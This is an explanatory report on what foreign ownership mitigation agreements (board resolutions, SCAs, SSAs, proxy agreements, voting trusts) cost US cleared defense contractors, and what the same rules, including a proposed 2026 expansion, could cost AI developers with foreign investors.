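# What foreign ownership mitigation costs cleared defense contractors, and what it would cost AI developers

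## Why foreign-owned contractors need a mitigation agreement

Private companies do much of the United States government's classified work, from building satellites to writing software, and they need a facility clearance to do it. A company with significant foreign owners can get a clearance only by accepting limits on what those owners may see and decide, set out in a mitigation agreement with the government. Officials call the underlying problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

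Depending on the mitigation agreement, a foreign-owned contractor may have to pay directors its owner did not choose, staff a security committee and run its networks separately from its owner's. An AI developer with foreign investors would come under the same rules if it wanted classified contracts, so the natural way to estimate its costs is to start with what cleared defense contractors pay.

### Who grants a facility clearance

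A facility clearance is the government's finding that an organization may have access to classified information up to a certain level, which can be Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Despite its name, it applies to the organization rather than a building. A company needs further approval to store classified material on its own premises. Many cleared companies never seek this approval because their staff do the classified work at government sites or at another contractor's.

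Around 1990, an estimated 21 federal agencies were imposing their own security requirements on contractors, which differed even in the type of safe, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). That notice turned the department's manual for cleared contractors into a binding regulation. A single National Industrial Security Program replaced these separate requirements. Five agencies now supervise the program, and the Department of Defense has the largest share of the contractors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out the department's supervision, and in 2020 it also served 33 other agencies under agreements. It then oversaw about 12,500 cleared entities, including subsidiaries and branch offices. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* lists the agency's tasks as processing and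 issuing clearances and monitoring whether their holders still qualify.

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need the access for legitimate government work. It must also exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must each have a clearance. Finally, the company must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) "to such a degree" that clearing it would go against the national interest.

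It follows from that list that a foreign corporation cannot hold a facility clearance, so the company in question is always a US one with a foreign owner, lender or partner. It also follows that foreign ownership does not automatically disqualify a company, because it is a matter of degree, which DCSA judges.

### What counts as foreign ownership, control or influence

Section 117.11 of eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) defines a US company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's management or operations in a way that could give someone unauthorized access to classified information or harm the company's performance of a classified contract. A foreign owner who never sees a classified document still meets the test if they could withhold money and staff from a classified program.

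The term "foreign interest" includes foreign governments and their agencies, any business organized under foreign law, and anyone who is not a U.S. citizen or national. Interests from allied and rival countries are treated the same at this stage. A founder who lives in California on a green card is therefore a foreign interest, and so is a pension fund in Toronto.

The 2020 rule also covers a foreign owner who has never interfered in the company. Section 117.11 applies to power that a foreign party is "currently exercising, or could prospectively exercise". In its introduction to the rule, the Department of Defense described this power more broadly, as existing "whether or not exercised, and whether or not exercisable", which seems to include even a right that its holder has no present means of using. The introduction's wording is often mistaken for the definition, but the difference hardly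 matters for a shareholder with ordinary votes.

The section also appears to contain a drafting error. It begins with the power of a "foreign interest", but its wording on prospective use refers to a "foreign government". Read literally, that might leave out a private owner that has power but isn't using it. The parallel rule for all agencies, in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, uses "foreign interest" throughout and expressly includes an interest that is not using its power but could. It is safer for a company to plan on that broader reading.

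The power may be direct or indirect. Placing a Delaware holding company between a foreign parent and the contractor does not keep the parent out of DCSA's review, which covers the immediate, intermediate and ultimate parents. The power can also come from something other than shares. Section 117.11 lists contractual arrangements, "other means", and the ability to influence the choice of even one board member. Its remedies for cases without foreign ownership include changing or ending loan agreements, reducing income from foreign sources, clearing up problem debt, and showing that the company could survive financially without the foreign party. A company with no foreign shareholders could therefore be under FOCI because of a foreign lender or a dominant foreign customer.

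Whether it is, and how much protection the case requires, depends on a list of factors that eCFR sets out in the same section. Several concern the foreign side:

- the record of espionage against US targets, whether economic or governmental;
- whether a foreign government owns or controls the company, wholly or in part, directly or indirectly;
- what security and information-exchange agreements exist between the countries involved;
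- the source, nature and extent of the foreign interest, including whether it is a majority or a minority holding.

Other factors are how sensitive the information is, whether the US company has faced enforcement for transferring technology without authorization, and how well it has complied with US laws and contracts. The last factor is anything else that shows a foreign interest is able to control or influence the company.

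DCSA weighs these factors "in the aggregate". The regulation doesn't assign them weights or set a percentage of shares above which a company is under FOCI or below which it is not. Two companies with the same percentage of foreign ownership could therefore get different decisions if one has a British private investor and does Secret-level work, while the other has a state fund from a country with a record of spying and wants access to intelligence programs. This makes the outcome hard to predict from outside, and any estimate for an AI developer will depend on who its investors are as well as how much they own.

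### Why the company is ineligible until it signs

The ordinary rules for classified information apply mainly to individuals. An employee needs a personal clearance and a reason to know the particular secret. But a shareholder who elects the board can, without a clearance, use the board to replace the chief executive, sell the division that does the classified work, or pressure a cleared manager whose job depends on the shareholder's goodwill. The government therefore asks for changes in how the company is governed, in addition to physical security and background checks.

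A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that applies for a clearance is ineligible until it has measures in place that satisfy the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). These range from a simple board resolution to a voting trust, in which US citizens take legal title to the foreign owner's shares.

Companies that already hold a clearance are treated more leniently. They must notify DCSA when they begin negotiating with a foreign buyer, and they must submit a mitigation plan. A company may keep its clearance while it negotiates mitigation measures in good faith, if there is no sign that classified information is at risk. If it cannot or will not agree on acceptable measures, DCSA invalidates the clearance. Under the rules in the eCFR, the company then may not bid for or win new classified contracts, and it may continue existing ones only if the government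 customer agrees. If no measure can remove the risk, DCSA revokes the clearance.

In exceptional circumstances, DCSA may grant a limited clearance to a company that is unable or unwilling to mitigate its foreign ownership. The clearance covers a single, closely defined contract, and the government customer must confirm that the access is essential. A company owned or controlled by a foreign government cannot get one for the most sensitive categories of information, so this option would be of little use if a firm controlled by a sovereign fund wanted Top Secret work.

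For now, these requirements apply only to classified contracts. Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense proposed in May 2026 to extend FOCI requirements to contracts that involve no classified work, including commercial-type contracts if a designated senior official sees a potential national security risk. If the department adopts the proposal in that form, a company could have to consider mitigation even if it never seeks access to classified information. According to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*, the disclosure requirements would reach 38,000 contractors, about three times the number of cleared entities that DCSA oversaw in 2020. Lawyers and procurement groups objected that the proposal could delay purchases and that its exemption for commercial contractors was unclear.

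### Which costs count

A direct cost of mitigation is money that the company itself spends because of the agreement, such as an outside director's fee or a lawyer's bill. Mitigation also causes losses that no invoice records. These are indirect costs, and they may well be larger. (Government accountants use "indirect cost" differently, for the overhead that a company spreads across its contracts.)

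One indirect cost comes from the owner's loss of control. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains that under the strictest agreements, the foreign investor gives up the powers of ownership to three cleared US citizens and keeps a say only in a few matters, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or a sale of the company's assets. An investor might pay less for shares that come with so little power. The investor bears that loss, so it will not appear in the company's accounts.

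The company also bears the cost of contracts that it loses or starts late. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, estimates that a facility clearance typically takes three to six months and that mitigation could add six months to a year. So a company might wait nine to eighteen months before it can start classified work.

The Department of Defense has estimated the cost of one such delay. Some foreign-owned companies used to need a separate finding that their access to the most sensitive information served the national interest, which held up their work by at least 60 days. Congress dropped the requirement for a small group of companies with parents in Britain, Canada or Australia, and in the 2020 rule the department valued the time saved at $11.81 million a year. It assumed that the delays had taken 320 hours a year from each of 20 people at each of 18 large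 companies (the security officer and 19 cleared employees) and from each of nine people at each of two small companies (the security officer and eight employees). The total is about 121,000 hours a year, or roughly $590,000 per company. The estimate covers only staff time. It could be too low because it leaves out profit on the delayed contract, or too high because it assumes the staff had no other useful work in the meantime. Still, it suggests that waiting can cost as much as some of the items a company pays for.

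Third, direct cost excludes the security spending of every cleared company, whoever owns it, such as secure rooms, guards, and staff time spent on clearance paperwork. It also excludes export licenses, which any US company needs to send controlled technology abroad. DCSA notes that foreign-owned companies must meet all the requirements that apply to other cleared firms, and mitigation adds to them.

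These ordinary costs are large. From a survey covering fiscal year 2017, the Department of Defense estimated that the 3,658 facilities approved to store classified material spent about $1.41 billion on security, with an upper bound of $1.49 billion. The average was $133,612 for a small business and $864,662 for a larger one. Excluding the very largest facilities, which spent about $4.8 million each, lowers the second average to $432,312. The government pays to process facility clearances and to investigate contractor employees' backgrounds. These spending figures include any mitigation staff whom foreign-owned respondents counted as security labor. Because the department published only totals, the figures show the rough scale of the ordinary burden but cannot be used to isolate the extra burden of mitigation.

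Even among direct costs, not all of the money is extra. Suppose a company pays one of its directors $100,000 a year. It signs a mitigation agreement, the director leaves, and an outside director takes the seat for the same fee. The gross cost of the outside director is $100,000. The incremental cost, meaning the part that the company would not have borne without the agreement, is nothing. If the outside director asks for $130,000, the incremental cost is $30,000. If the seat had belonged to an executive of the parent company who drew no fee for it, the whole $130,000 is incremental. (All these fees are invented.)

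Every cleared company must have a facility security officer, so the officer's basic salary is not a cost of mitigation, but the hours the officer spends advising the security committee are. If those hours grow enough that the company hires a deputy, the deputy's salary is also a cost of mitigation.

The Department of Defense used similar reasoning for its own rule, taking contractors' existing security spending as a baseline and counting only what the rule would change. That came to $10.52 million a year for the public, less than 1 percent of the baseline. A company's published accounts rarely include enough information for this calculation. They may show what an outside director earns, but not what the board would have looked like under different owners. Published amounts are therefore mostly gross costs, and the incremental cost can be anywhere from zero to the full amount.

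Both are costs before the company recovers any money through the prices it charges the government. Each contractor's security agreement does not commit the government to pay anything. Other contracts may provide for security costs, though, and the Department of Defense says these "may be properly chargeable" if the contracting agency agrees. How much a company recovers depends on the type of contract and on how much of its business is with the government. A defense contractor with mostly cost-reimbursement work might recover a large part of its bill through overhead, while an AI developer that earns most of its revenue from commercial customers would probably recover much less of the same bill.

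## What each type of agreement obliges a company to buy

What a company has to buy depends first on which of five mitigation agreements it signs. The choice depends mostly on whether the foreign owner can put someone on the company's board and whether it controls the company. But *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), the Department of Defense manual for officials who review foreign ownership, cautions that these are not approved criteria for choosing an agreement, and that DCSA can reject or change any plan a company proposes.

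### Minority owners: the board resolution and the SCA

The lightest arrangement is a board resolution, a formal statement by the company's directors. It is appropriate when a foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a board seat. DCSA gives the example of a British national who owns 10% of the voting stock and cannot appoint anyone to the board. The Department of Energy's *FOCI Mitigation Agreement Definitions* gives the same criterion.

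Under section 117.11 in the eCFR, the directors must pass a resolution that names the shareholder, describes the type and number of shares, acknowledges the company's security obligations, and certifies that the shareholder does not need classified information and will not get it. The parallel rule for all agencies, also in the eCFR, requires a further promise that neither the shareholder nor any representative will hold a position from which they could influence classified work. The board certifies every year that the resolution is still effective, and it gives copies to its members and key managers.

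The shareholder otherwise keeps its ordinary rights, and the regulation sets no special limit on the classified information the company may see. The company needs no new director or committee, and pays only for some legal drafting and an annual certification.

A special board resolution is "substantially more demanding" than a plain one, according to *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs* by ISI, a security vendor. ISI traces it to the part of the regulation on foreign influence that does not come from ownership, such as loans or foreign income. DCSA's own account of when it applies is confusing. Kitzman (2023), *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update*, a briefing by the head of the agency's vetting division, lists it for minority owners without control, but the next column describes those owners as having control. Even a plain resolution may come with a technology control plan,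 the written measures that keep controlled technology from foreign owners and staff. According to its *FOCI Action Plan*, the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, required one if the company had foreign board members or the case called for extra security.

The recurring costs start with the security control agreement (SCA), which applies when a foreign interest has a right to a board seat but does not effectively own or control the company. DCSA's example is a Danish corporation that owns 25% of the voting stock and can appoint a director. Under the SCA, an inside director represents the Danish owner on the board and takes part in business decisions but stays out of classified matters.

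In return, the company must seat at least one outside director, and the Department of Defense allows DCSA to ask for more if the risk warrants it. Outside directors must be US citizens who live in the United States and hold a clearance at the company's level. New outside directors must have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner, so a company cannot give the role to a director it already has, however independent that person is.

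The SCA also requires a government security committee, a permanent committee of the board that oversees classified and export-controlled work. The company must appoint a technology control officer and write a technology control plan. The committee meets DCSA at least once a year, and its chair sends the agency an annual compliance report. In 2020 DCSA also required a visitation plan to control meetings between the company's staff and its foreign affiliates.

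An SCA puts no limits on access, so the company can do Top Secret work if it otherwise qualifies. But it must pay for much more oversight than a board resolution requires, all because of one foreign board seat. Most of the same requirements apply to companies with a foreign majority owner.

### Controlling owners who keep their seats: the SSA

A special security agreement (SSA) applies when a foreign interest effectively owns or controls the company. The owner keeps its right to sit on the board and take a direct part in running the business, while the outside directors monitor its decisions. The owner cannot have a majority of the board, and its directors cannot have unauthorized access to classified information.

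Section 117.11 only denies the owner a board majority. The Department of Defense also tells DCSA to ensure that outside directors outnumber inside directors. A board with two inside directors representing the foreign owner, two company executives and one outside director would meet the wording of the regulation but fail the department's test. The department's test is probably stricter because the executives may owe their jobs to the owner, which makes their votes a weak safeguard. A larger group of outside directors can outvote the inside directors even when the executives abstain.

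Under the rule, the more board seats the owner wants, the more outside directors the company must pay for. A company with one inside director needs at least two outside directors, and a company with three inside directors needs at least four. DCSA describes a typical SSA board as three outside directors, one or two cleared executives, and one or two inside directors.

DCSA may also decide that the outside directors should be a majority of the whole board, depending on how risky the company's access is. On a board with three outside directors, two executives and two inside directors, the outside directors hold three of the seven seats. The company could give them a majority by adding two more outside directors and paying two more fees. It could also do so without extra fees by removing one executive and one inside director, but the owner would then have only one seat.

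Apart from the extra directors, a company under an SSA buys much the same things as one under an SCA. The main addition is an electronic communications plan, which shows how the company separates its networks from its owner's. The Department of Defense requires this plan under an SSA but does not list it among the standard requirements of an SCA. Whether the company needs other plans depends on how closely it works with its affiliates. The SSA expires after five years, so the company will probably have to pay for some of the legal work again.

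### Proscribed information and the national interest determination

The SSA is the only one of the five agreements with a special restriction on access. Under it, a company can work with Confidential and most Secret information, but it needs more permission for proscribed information, which the Department of Defense defines as:

- Top Secret information;
- communications security material, such as the keys and equipment that protect government messages (with an exception for some equipment that has no secret key loaded);
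- Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons and related material;
- information in special access programs, which have tighter controls than their classification level alone would require;
- sensitive compartmented information, which comes from intelligence sources and methods.

Some of these categories include material classified only as Secret, so the restriction can still apply to a company that never needs a Top Secret clearance.

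The extra permission is a national interest determination, a finding that the company's access is consistent with US national security interests. According to the Department of the Air Force's *National Interest Determinations* (2023), a handbook for its own staff, only the government can start the request, though the company may help prepare it. The program manager explains what the work requires, why giving it to this company serves national security, and whether the government could meet the need some other way. The official who decides then considers whether the company is the only source, how soon the work must begin, and whether a foreign country has shown interest in the technology.

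Three categories also need the agreement of the agency that controls them: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented information, the Department of Energy for Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency for communications security. Under the all-agency rule in the eCFR, each agency has 30 days to reply, but it can use that reply to ask for more information. It then only has to send an update every 30 days until it decides, so a decision may take much longer than 30 days.

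The sources disagree about who makes the final decision. Under the current regulation, it is the agency that oversees the contractor's security. Under the Air Force handbook, the official in charge of the program decides on Top Secret work, while DCSA coordinates the request and makes a recommendation. Either way, the burden on the company is mostly delay and the risk of a refusal.

The burden is heaviest at the start. A determination can cover a single contract or a whole program, and the agencies that control a category can agree to all of a company's future access to it. If its access needs stay the same, the company doesn't need their agreement again when it renews the contract, receives another task order under it, or renews its SSA. A company with one long program may go through the process once, while one that bids on many unrelated programs could face it repeatedly.

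Since October 2020, companies under an SSA have not needed a national interest determination if they belong to the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping of the United States and a few close allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia. The conference report reproduced in Wifcon's *Removal of National Interest Determination Requirements for Certain Entities* shows that the House had singled out these determinations as an especially urgent problem. The House also wanted to let the Secretary of Defense exempt companies early if they had a long record of good security and had already been approved for proscribed information.

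The Department of the Air Force reads the exemption as requiring the ultimate parent and every intermediate parent to belong to the grouping. A British group that held its US contractor through a Luxembourg company would apparently still need a determination. A German or Japanese owner would need one no matter how good its record. The exemption removes only this step, so an exempt company still has to pay for the outside directors, the committee and the plans.

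The Department of Defense also cannot award a contract that requires proscribed information to a company that a foreign government effectively owns or controls, unless the Secretary of Defense or a delegate grants a waiver. Under an SSA, a company controlled by a sovereign fund might therefore need both a favorable determination and a waiver. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, it needs neither, because the government treats those arrangements as canceling the foreign control.

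### Owners who hand over their votes: the proxy agreement and the voting trust

A proxy agreement, like an SSA, applies when a foreign interest effectively owns or controls the company. The owner hands its voting rights to cleared US citizens called proxy holders, and the company gets unrestricted eligibility for classified work. Since both agreements are available to the same owner, this eligibility is the main benefit the owner gets for giving up control.

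DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a template that the agency adapts to each case, calls for at least three proxy holders. All of them join the board, and only they can appoint or remove the other directors. Kitzman's briefing states that inside directors, who represent the owner, are not allowed. The ban follows from the purpose of the agreement, because an inside director would have a say in decisions that the owner has handed over.

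Besides its right to dividends, the owner keeps a say in a few major decisions, such as a merger. It chooses the first nominees for proxy holder and can veto their successors without giving a reason. If it vetoes three in a row, the third nominee takes the seat with DCSA's approval, unless the owner appeals with reasonable cause. The owner can remove a proxy holder only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, or with DCSA's permission for a breach of the agreement. It receives financial reports, can ask written questions about them, and normally meets the proxy holders once a year. It can sell its shares after telling DCSA.

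The owner gives up even some control over borrowing. The proxy holders can pledge the company's assets without the owner's approval only if the loan is for working capital or capital improvements. For example, they could mortgage the company's buildings to pay for new ones.

The most expensive requirement may be independence. Under section 117.11, the company must be organized, structured and financed to operate as a viable business without its foreign owner. DCSA notes no such requirement for an SSA. The template requires the company to satisfy the Department of Defense that it is financially self-reliant and that it and its affiliates do not depend on each other. A subsidiary whose parent runs its payroll, computer systems and accounts might have to hire staff for that work or buy it from someone else. A subsidiary that loses money and relies on cash from its parent could have trouble qualifying.

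The company can keep some dealings with its owner while remaining independent. Under the template, it can share employees or services with its affiliates if DCSA approves the plan first. The security committee can itself approve ordinary commercial contracts with affiliates. It can also approve using the same outside law firm or accountant as an affiliate, though DCSA can overrule that decision. The cost of separation depends on how much the company used to get from its parent and how much of that DCSA lets it keep.

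The template also adds some smaller purchases:

- The company pays the proxy holders and covers their travel and other expenses.
- The company and the owner must both protect the proxy holders against legal claims, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. They may buy insurance for this.
- The proxy holders appoint an independent auditor to examine the company's books every year.
- The company needs a technology control officer.
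- It has to prepare plans for technology control, electronic communications, dealings with affiliates and the location of its offices, and keep records of visits.

These duties can apply beyond the part of the company that does classified work. The template binds every subsidiary that the company controls, now or later, even though signing gives the subsidiary no right to a clearance. A company with a small defense unit and several large commercial subsidiaries could have to apply visit rules and communications controls to all of them. It might avoid some of this by putting the defense unit in a separate company and having only that company sign.

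The template is good evidence of what DCSA asks for, but it isn't a record of any company's actual agreement. It still cites paragraph numbers from the manual that the 2020 rule replaced, so some of its terms may have changed.

Under a voting trust, the foreign owner transfers legal title to its shares to the US citizens, who are then called trustees. DCSA describes voting trusts and proxy agreements as otherwise substantially identical, with the same freedom from access limits, the same board and the same five-year term. A company should therefore have to buy almost the same things under either one, plus the legal work of transferring the title and later returning it under a voting trust. This extra step has no obvious benefit for the company, since a proxy agreement already gives it full access.

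### Where the boundaries fall

Four invented companies show how much the bill can change with small differences in an owner's rights.

Corporate Compliance Insights says mitigation may become necessary at a foreign interest of 5% or more, although section 117.11 contains no percentage. If a Canadian investor owns 10% of a US software company and has no right to a board seat, a board resolution should be enough unless the investor has the votes to elect a director. Some companies use cumulative voting, in which shareholders can give all their votes to one candidate. If such a company elects ten directors at once, anyone with more than one-eleventh of the votes, about 9.1%, can be sure of electing one, so the Canadian investor could put someone on the board.

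If the same investor still owns 10% but negotiates the right to appoint one director, the company probably needs an SCA, with an outside director, a security committee, a technology control officer and the plans that go with them. Leaving the seat empty makes no obvious difference, because the test is whether the investor has a right to representation. If the investor gives up that right in writing, the company might again need only a board resolution, so it is worth asking early how much the investor wants the seat.

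An investor with 40% and a veto is the hardest case, because there is no fixed point at which a minority owner effectively controls a company. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that a veto over board decisions can call for more than a board resolution or an SCA. Much would depend on what the investor can block. A veto over the budget or the choice of chief executive looks like control, while a veto over changes to the investor's own class of shares looks more like ordinary protection for a minority owner.

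The outcome also depends on who owns the other 60%. A single American family that owns all of it can usually outvote the investor, but if it is split among thousands of small shareholders and many don't vote, the investor may win every election. At a meeting where 75% of all shares vote, the investor's 40% is about 53% of the votes cast. An SSA seems more likely if the veto is broad or the shareholders are scattered, while an SCA remains possible if the veto is narrow and there is a single large US owner. DCSA can also combine features of different agreements, so the cost of a case like this is hard to estimate in advance.

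In the last case, a foreign company owns 100% of a US contractor that needs Top Secret access. An SCA is not available, so the choice is between an SSA and a proxy agreement or voting trust. If the owner is a private Australian company whose parent companies are all Australian, the contractor can get the access it needs under an SSA without a determination, and the owner has little reason to give up control. If the owner is Japanese, the contractor needs a determination to do Top Secret work under an SSA, and a refusal could force it to change the contract, give it up or accept a proxy agreement.

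The Japanese owner's decision probably depends on how much of the contractor's revenue requires proscribed information. If the share is 5%, the owner might keep the SSA and risk losing that revenue. If it is 80%, the owner may prefer to pay for a proxy agreement and let other people run the company, because under the SSA the company would have to wait for permission before doing most of its work.

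The table shows which items a company may have to pay for under each of the five arrangements. "If needed" means the item depends on the case or on DCSA's request. The audit entry for the voting trust is inferred from the proxy template.

| Cost item | Board resolution | SCA | SSA | Proxy agreement | Voting trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared outsiders on the board | None | At least one outside director | More outside than inside directors, typically three | At least three proxy holders | Three trustees |
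| Government security committee | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology control officer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology control plan | If needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic communications plan | If needed | If needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control and records of visits | If needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for dealings with affiliates | If needed | If needed | If needed | Yes | Yes |
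| Plan for the location of offices | If needed | If needed | If needed | Yes | Yes |
| Finances and management independent of the owner | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit as a term of the agreement | Not in the regulation | Not in the regulation | Not in the regulation | Yes | Probably |
| Yearly reporting | Certification | Report and meeting | Report and meeting | Report and meeting | Report and meeting |
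| National interest determination for proscribed information | No | No | Yes, unless exempt | No | No |

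## Applying for mitigation and the official cost estimates

A company starts paying for mitigation before it has an agreement, because it first has to report its ownership to DCSA on Standard Form 328 (SF 328), the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. The form covers foreign shareholders, directors, debts, income and contracts. Every company that wants a facility clearance has to complete it, so the cost of mitigation is only the extra work that foreign ownership causes, plus the negotiations that follow if DCSA decides the company needs an agreement.

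Most of the public evidence on this stage comes from MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025). MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, spent July to November 2025 asking contractors and their advisers how security requirements affect the speed and cost of defense work.

### From the SF 328 to a signed agreement

The first expense is tracing ownership. The company's security, legal and finance staff collect records from subsidiaries, parent companies, investors and suppliers. They also prepare an organization chart and a capitalization table, which lists the company's shareholders. It isn't clear how small a holding must be before the company can leave it out. One of MITRE's interviewees had listed investors down to 1%, and DCSA still asked for more.

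Companies have to get much of the information from others. A foreign parent may report under different standards, and privacy law may limit what it can pass on. Getting information from venture capital funds is especially difficult because the form asks for business details they don't normally share. Companies often ask these investors to speak to DCSA directly, which delays the application further.

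The company pays for most of this work through salaries, and it often hires outside lawyers who know DCSA's procedures. A small company may also pay a security vendor to help with the supporting documents. Investors probably pay their own lawyers, unless the company has agreed to reimburse them. DCSA charges no fee because the government pays to process clearances.

The current version of the form dates from May 2025. It has one fewer question than the old one and better definitions, but it requires more detail. Most interviewees said it took them longer to complete. Several complained about a question on foreign suppliers, which they thought had more to do with supply chains than with ownership.

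MITRE's respondents reported that completing the new form took an average of 138 hours, or about three and a half weeks for one full-time employee. Their answers ranged from 3 to 300 hours, depending on how many questions needed a "yes" and an explanation, and some were estimates rather than records. MITRE found that the whole process typically takes many months to a year. Most of that time is probably spent waiting for other people's answers, so hiring more staff might not shorten it much.

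The company then uploads the form to the National Industrial Security System (NISS), DCSA's online system for clearance records. DCSA often sends it back with questions, and the company pays its lawyers and staff again to answer them. If the second version is also incomplete, the company goes to the back of the line. By the time DCSA finishes, the business has often changed enough that the company must revise the form.

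MITRE found that final approval comes 40 weeks after submission on average. Three interviewees reported about two years, and said DCSA sent its first request for more information only after a year. MITRE also says in its summary that the review and mitigation process commonly takes 40 weeks or more. That doesn't necessarily follow from the average, because a few two-year cases could raise it to 40 weeks even if most companies finish sooner. Still, 40 weeks is about nine months, which matches the low end of the nine to eighteen months implied by Cooley GO's estimates.

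If DCSA finds that the company needs mitigation, it negotiates the terms with the company. The company's lawyers may also have to negotiate with the investors, because an agreement can require changes to board seats or other rights that an investor bought with its shares. An investor who gives up a veto may want something in return. That concession would also be a cost of mitigation, although it might appear in the price of the shares rather than in a legal bill.

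DCSA can let the company begin work under an interim letter. But companies often wait several months to more than two years for DCSA to sign an already negotiated agreement, and the interim measures are often stricter than the final ones. One company could not deal with its parent to get commercial technology, which delayed its work by more than a year. Interviewees said a new foreign-owned company can wait up to three years for its clearance after applying.

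Some of these costs recur. DCSA took 19 months to finalize one company's updated proxy agreement, although the changes were mostly administrative. Companies must also report material changes in their foreign ties, but in 2021 DCSA canceled its guidance on what counts as material, and it had not issued a replacement when MITRE finished its study. Some companies still follow the canceled guidance. A cautious company might pay a lawyer to review every new supplier or investor rather than risk failing to report a change that DCSA considers material.

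### How far the interviews can support a cost claim

MITRE's study had 105 participating organizations, but it refers to data from 6,734 people in one place and to the experiences of 6,734 companies in another. The larger number seems to be the 105 participants plus 6,629 companies that some of them represent. Twenty-one of the participants were security vendors representing 3,269 companies, and 14 were industry councils representing 3,360. The experience of these represented companies, about 98% of the total, reached MITRE through the vendors and councils, if at all. The other participants were 65 defense contractors (a category that included 12 academic institutions) and five companies that MITRE classed as nontraditional contractors.

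The group that knew about foreign ownership was much smaller. MITRE gives its size as 21 companies and individuals, but the parts add up to 23, perhaps because two belonged to more than one category:

- 11 companies under mitigation agreements;
- 6 security vendors that serve foreign-owned companies;
- 3 lawyers;
- 3 security practitioners with earlier experience of foreign ownership cases.

The researchers used semi-structured interviews, online questionnaires and focus groups. They sorted the answers by theme, calculated simple statistics, and compared the problems people raised with published laws, regulations and oversight reports. These methods are reasonable for finding out which steps exist, who does the work and where applications are delayed. If several companies independently describe waiting more than a year for a signature, such waits almost certainly happen.

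It is a weaker basis for saying what a typical application costs. The estimates could be too high, because the companies would benefit from lighter requirements and the vendors and lawyers make money from the difficulty of the process. But companies that gave up on a clearance are probably missing from the group under mitigation agreements, and including them might make the process look worse. The interviewees also accepted that foreign ownership poses a real risk, and MITRE concluded that the government should make the requirements more efficient and flexible without reducing them.

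MITRE also doesn't say how many people's answers went into the average of 138 hours. The answers ranged from 3 to 300 hours, so the average would depend heavily on who responded. It seems safer to treat 138 hours as plausible for a company with several foreign ties than as an average for all applicants. DCSA's records of submission and approval dates would be a better test of the 40-week figure.

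### The rule proposed in May 2026

The Department of Defense published its proposed rule for unclassified work in the Federal Register on May 7, 2026. The rule would apply to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required the change.

A bidder would have to submit an SF 328 before making its offer, with contact details for any foreign owner who ultimately controls its shares. The office that needs the work would then decide, with DCSA's advice, whether the company's ownership poses a risk. If the company can reduce the risk, it would have to agree to the necessary measures when it wins the contract and put them in place within 90 calendar days. The same deadline would apply if the government extends or modifies the contract, or if a risk appears later.

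Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a contract above the threshold unless NISS listed the company as eligible. The main contractor would also have to make sure that any subcontractor with a subcontract over $5 million is eligible.

A senior official, whom the department had not yet chosen, could override the exemption for commercial products and services only after finding a potential risk to national security because of sensitive data, systems or processes. This could matter to AI vendors that sell commercial services to the military. The department opposed a complete exemption, arguing that the risk depends on who owns a company and not necessarily on what it sells.

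MITRE's interviewees were already worried about the $5 million threshold in 2025, because many defense contracts have no single value. For example, the government might sign a contract with a guaranteed minimum of $2 million and then place two orders under it for $3 million each. Neither order exceeds $5 million, but together they total $6 million. Under one of several possible readings MITRE listed, the second order would trigger the requirements. The proposed rule mentions individual orders above $5 million, which suggests that each order is counted separately, but it doesn't expressly rule out adding orders together.

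Interviewees also expected the new cases to overwhelm DCSA and slow its work for cleared companies. Some feared that suppliers of unclassified goods would stop working with the department if mitigation became too burdensome. Companies that already had a clearance saw no reason to go through a second review, and MITRE recommended treating those in good standing as already qualified. The proposed rule does not exempt them, although a cleared company with an up-to-date form in NISS would presumably have less to do.

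The department does not appear to have published a final rule by early December 2026. In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), the law firm Covington had expected one before the end of the year. The comment period closed on July 6, and in mid-July the docket record for the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) listed 37 comments and no effective date.

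Congress may widen the rule further. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would lower the threshold to $500,000. As of July, the full Senate had not yet acted on the bill. At that threshold, a company could face an ownership review over a contract worth only a few times what the review and any mitigation might cost.

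### What the official estimate counts

The department estimates that its rule could affect 37,740 companies. Procurement records for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 show an average of 3,774 contractors a year with awards above $5 million, excluding purely commercial purchases. The department multiplied that average by two, assuming two bidders for each award, and then by five, assuming five subcontractors for each contractor. It estimates that 21,511 of the companies would be small businesses.

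The multiplication assumes five subcontractors for every bidder but leaves out the 7,548 bidders themselves. Adding them would give 45,288. But the true number could also be much lower, because one subcontractor can work for several bidders and many subcontracts are probably worth less than $5 million. The department also assumed that the senior official would never override the commercial exemption, because it had no way to predict how often that would happen. That assumption is hard to reconcile with its argument that a complete exemption would defeat the purpose of the law.

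It gives three costs:

- $7,352,560 for completing the SF 328;
- $712,281 for using NISS;
- $168,534 a year for bidders to check that their information is complete and up to date.

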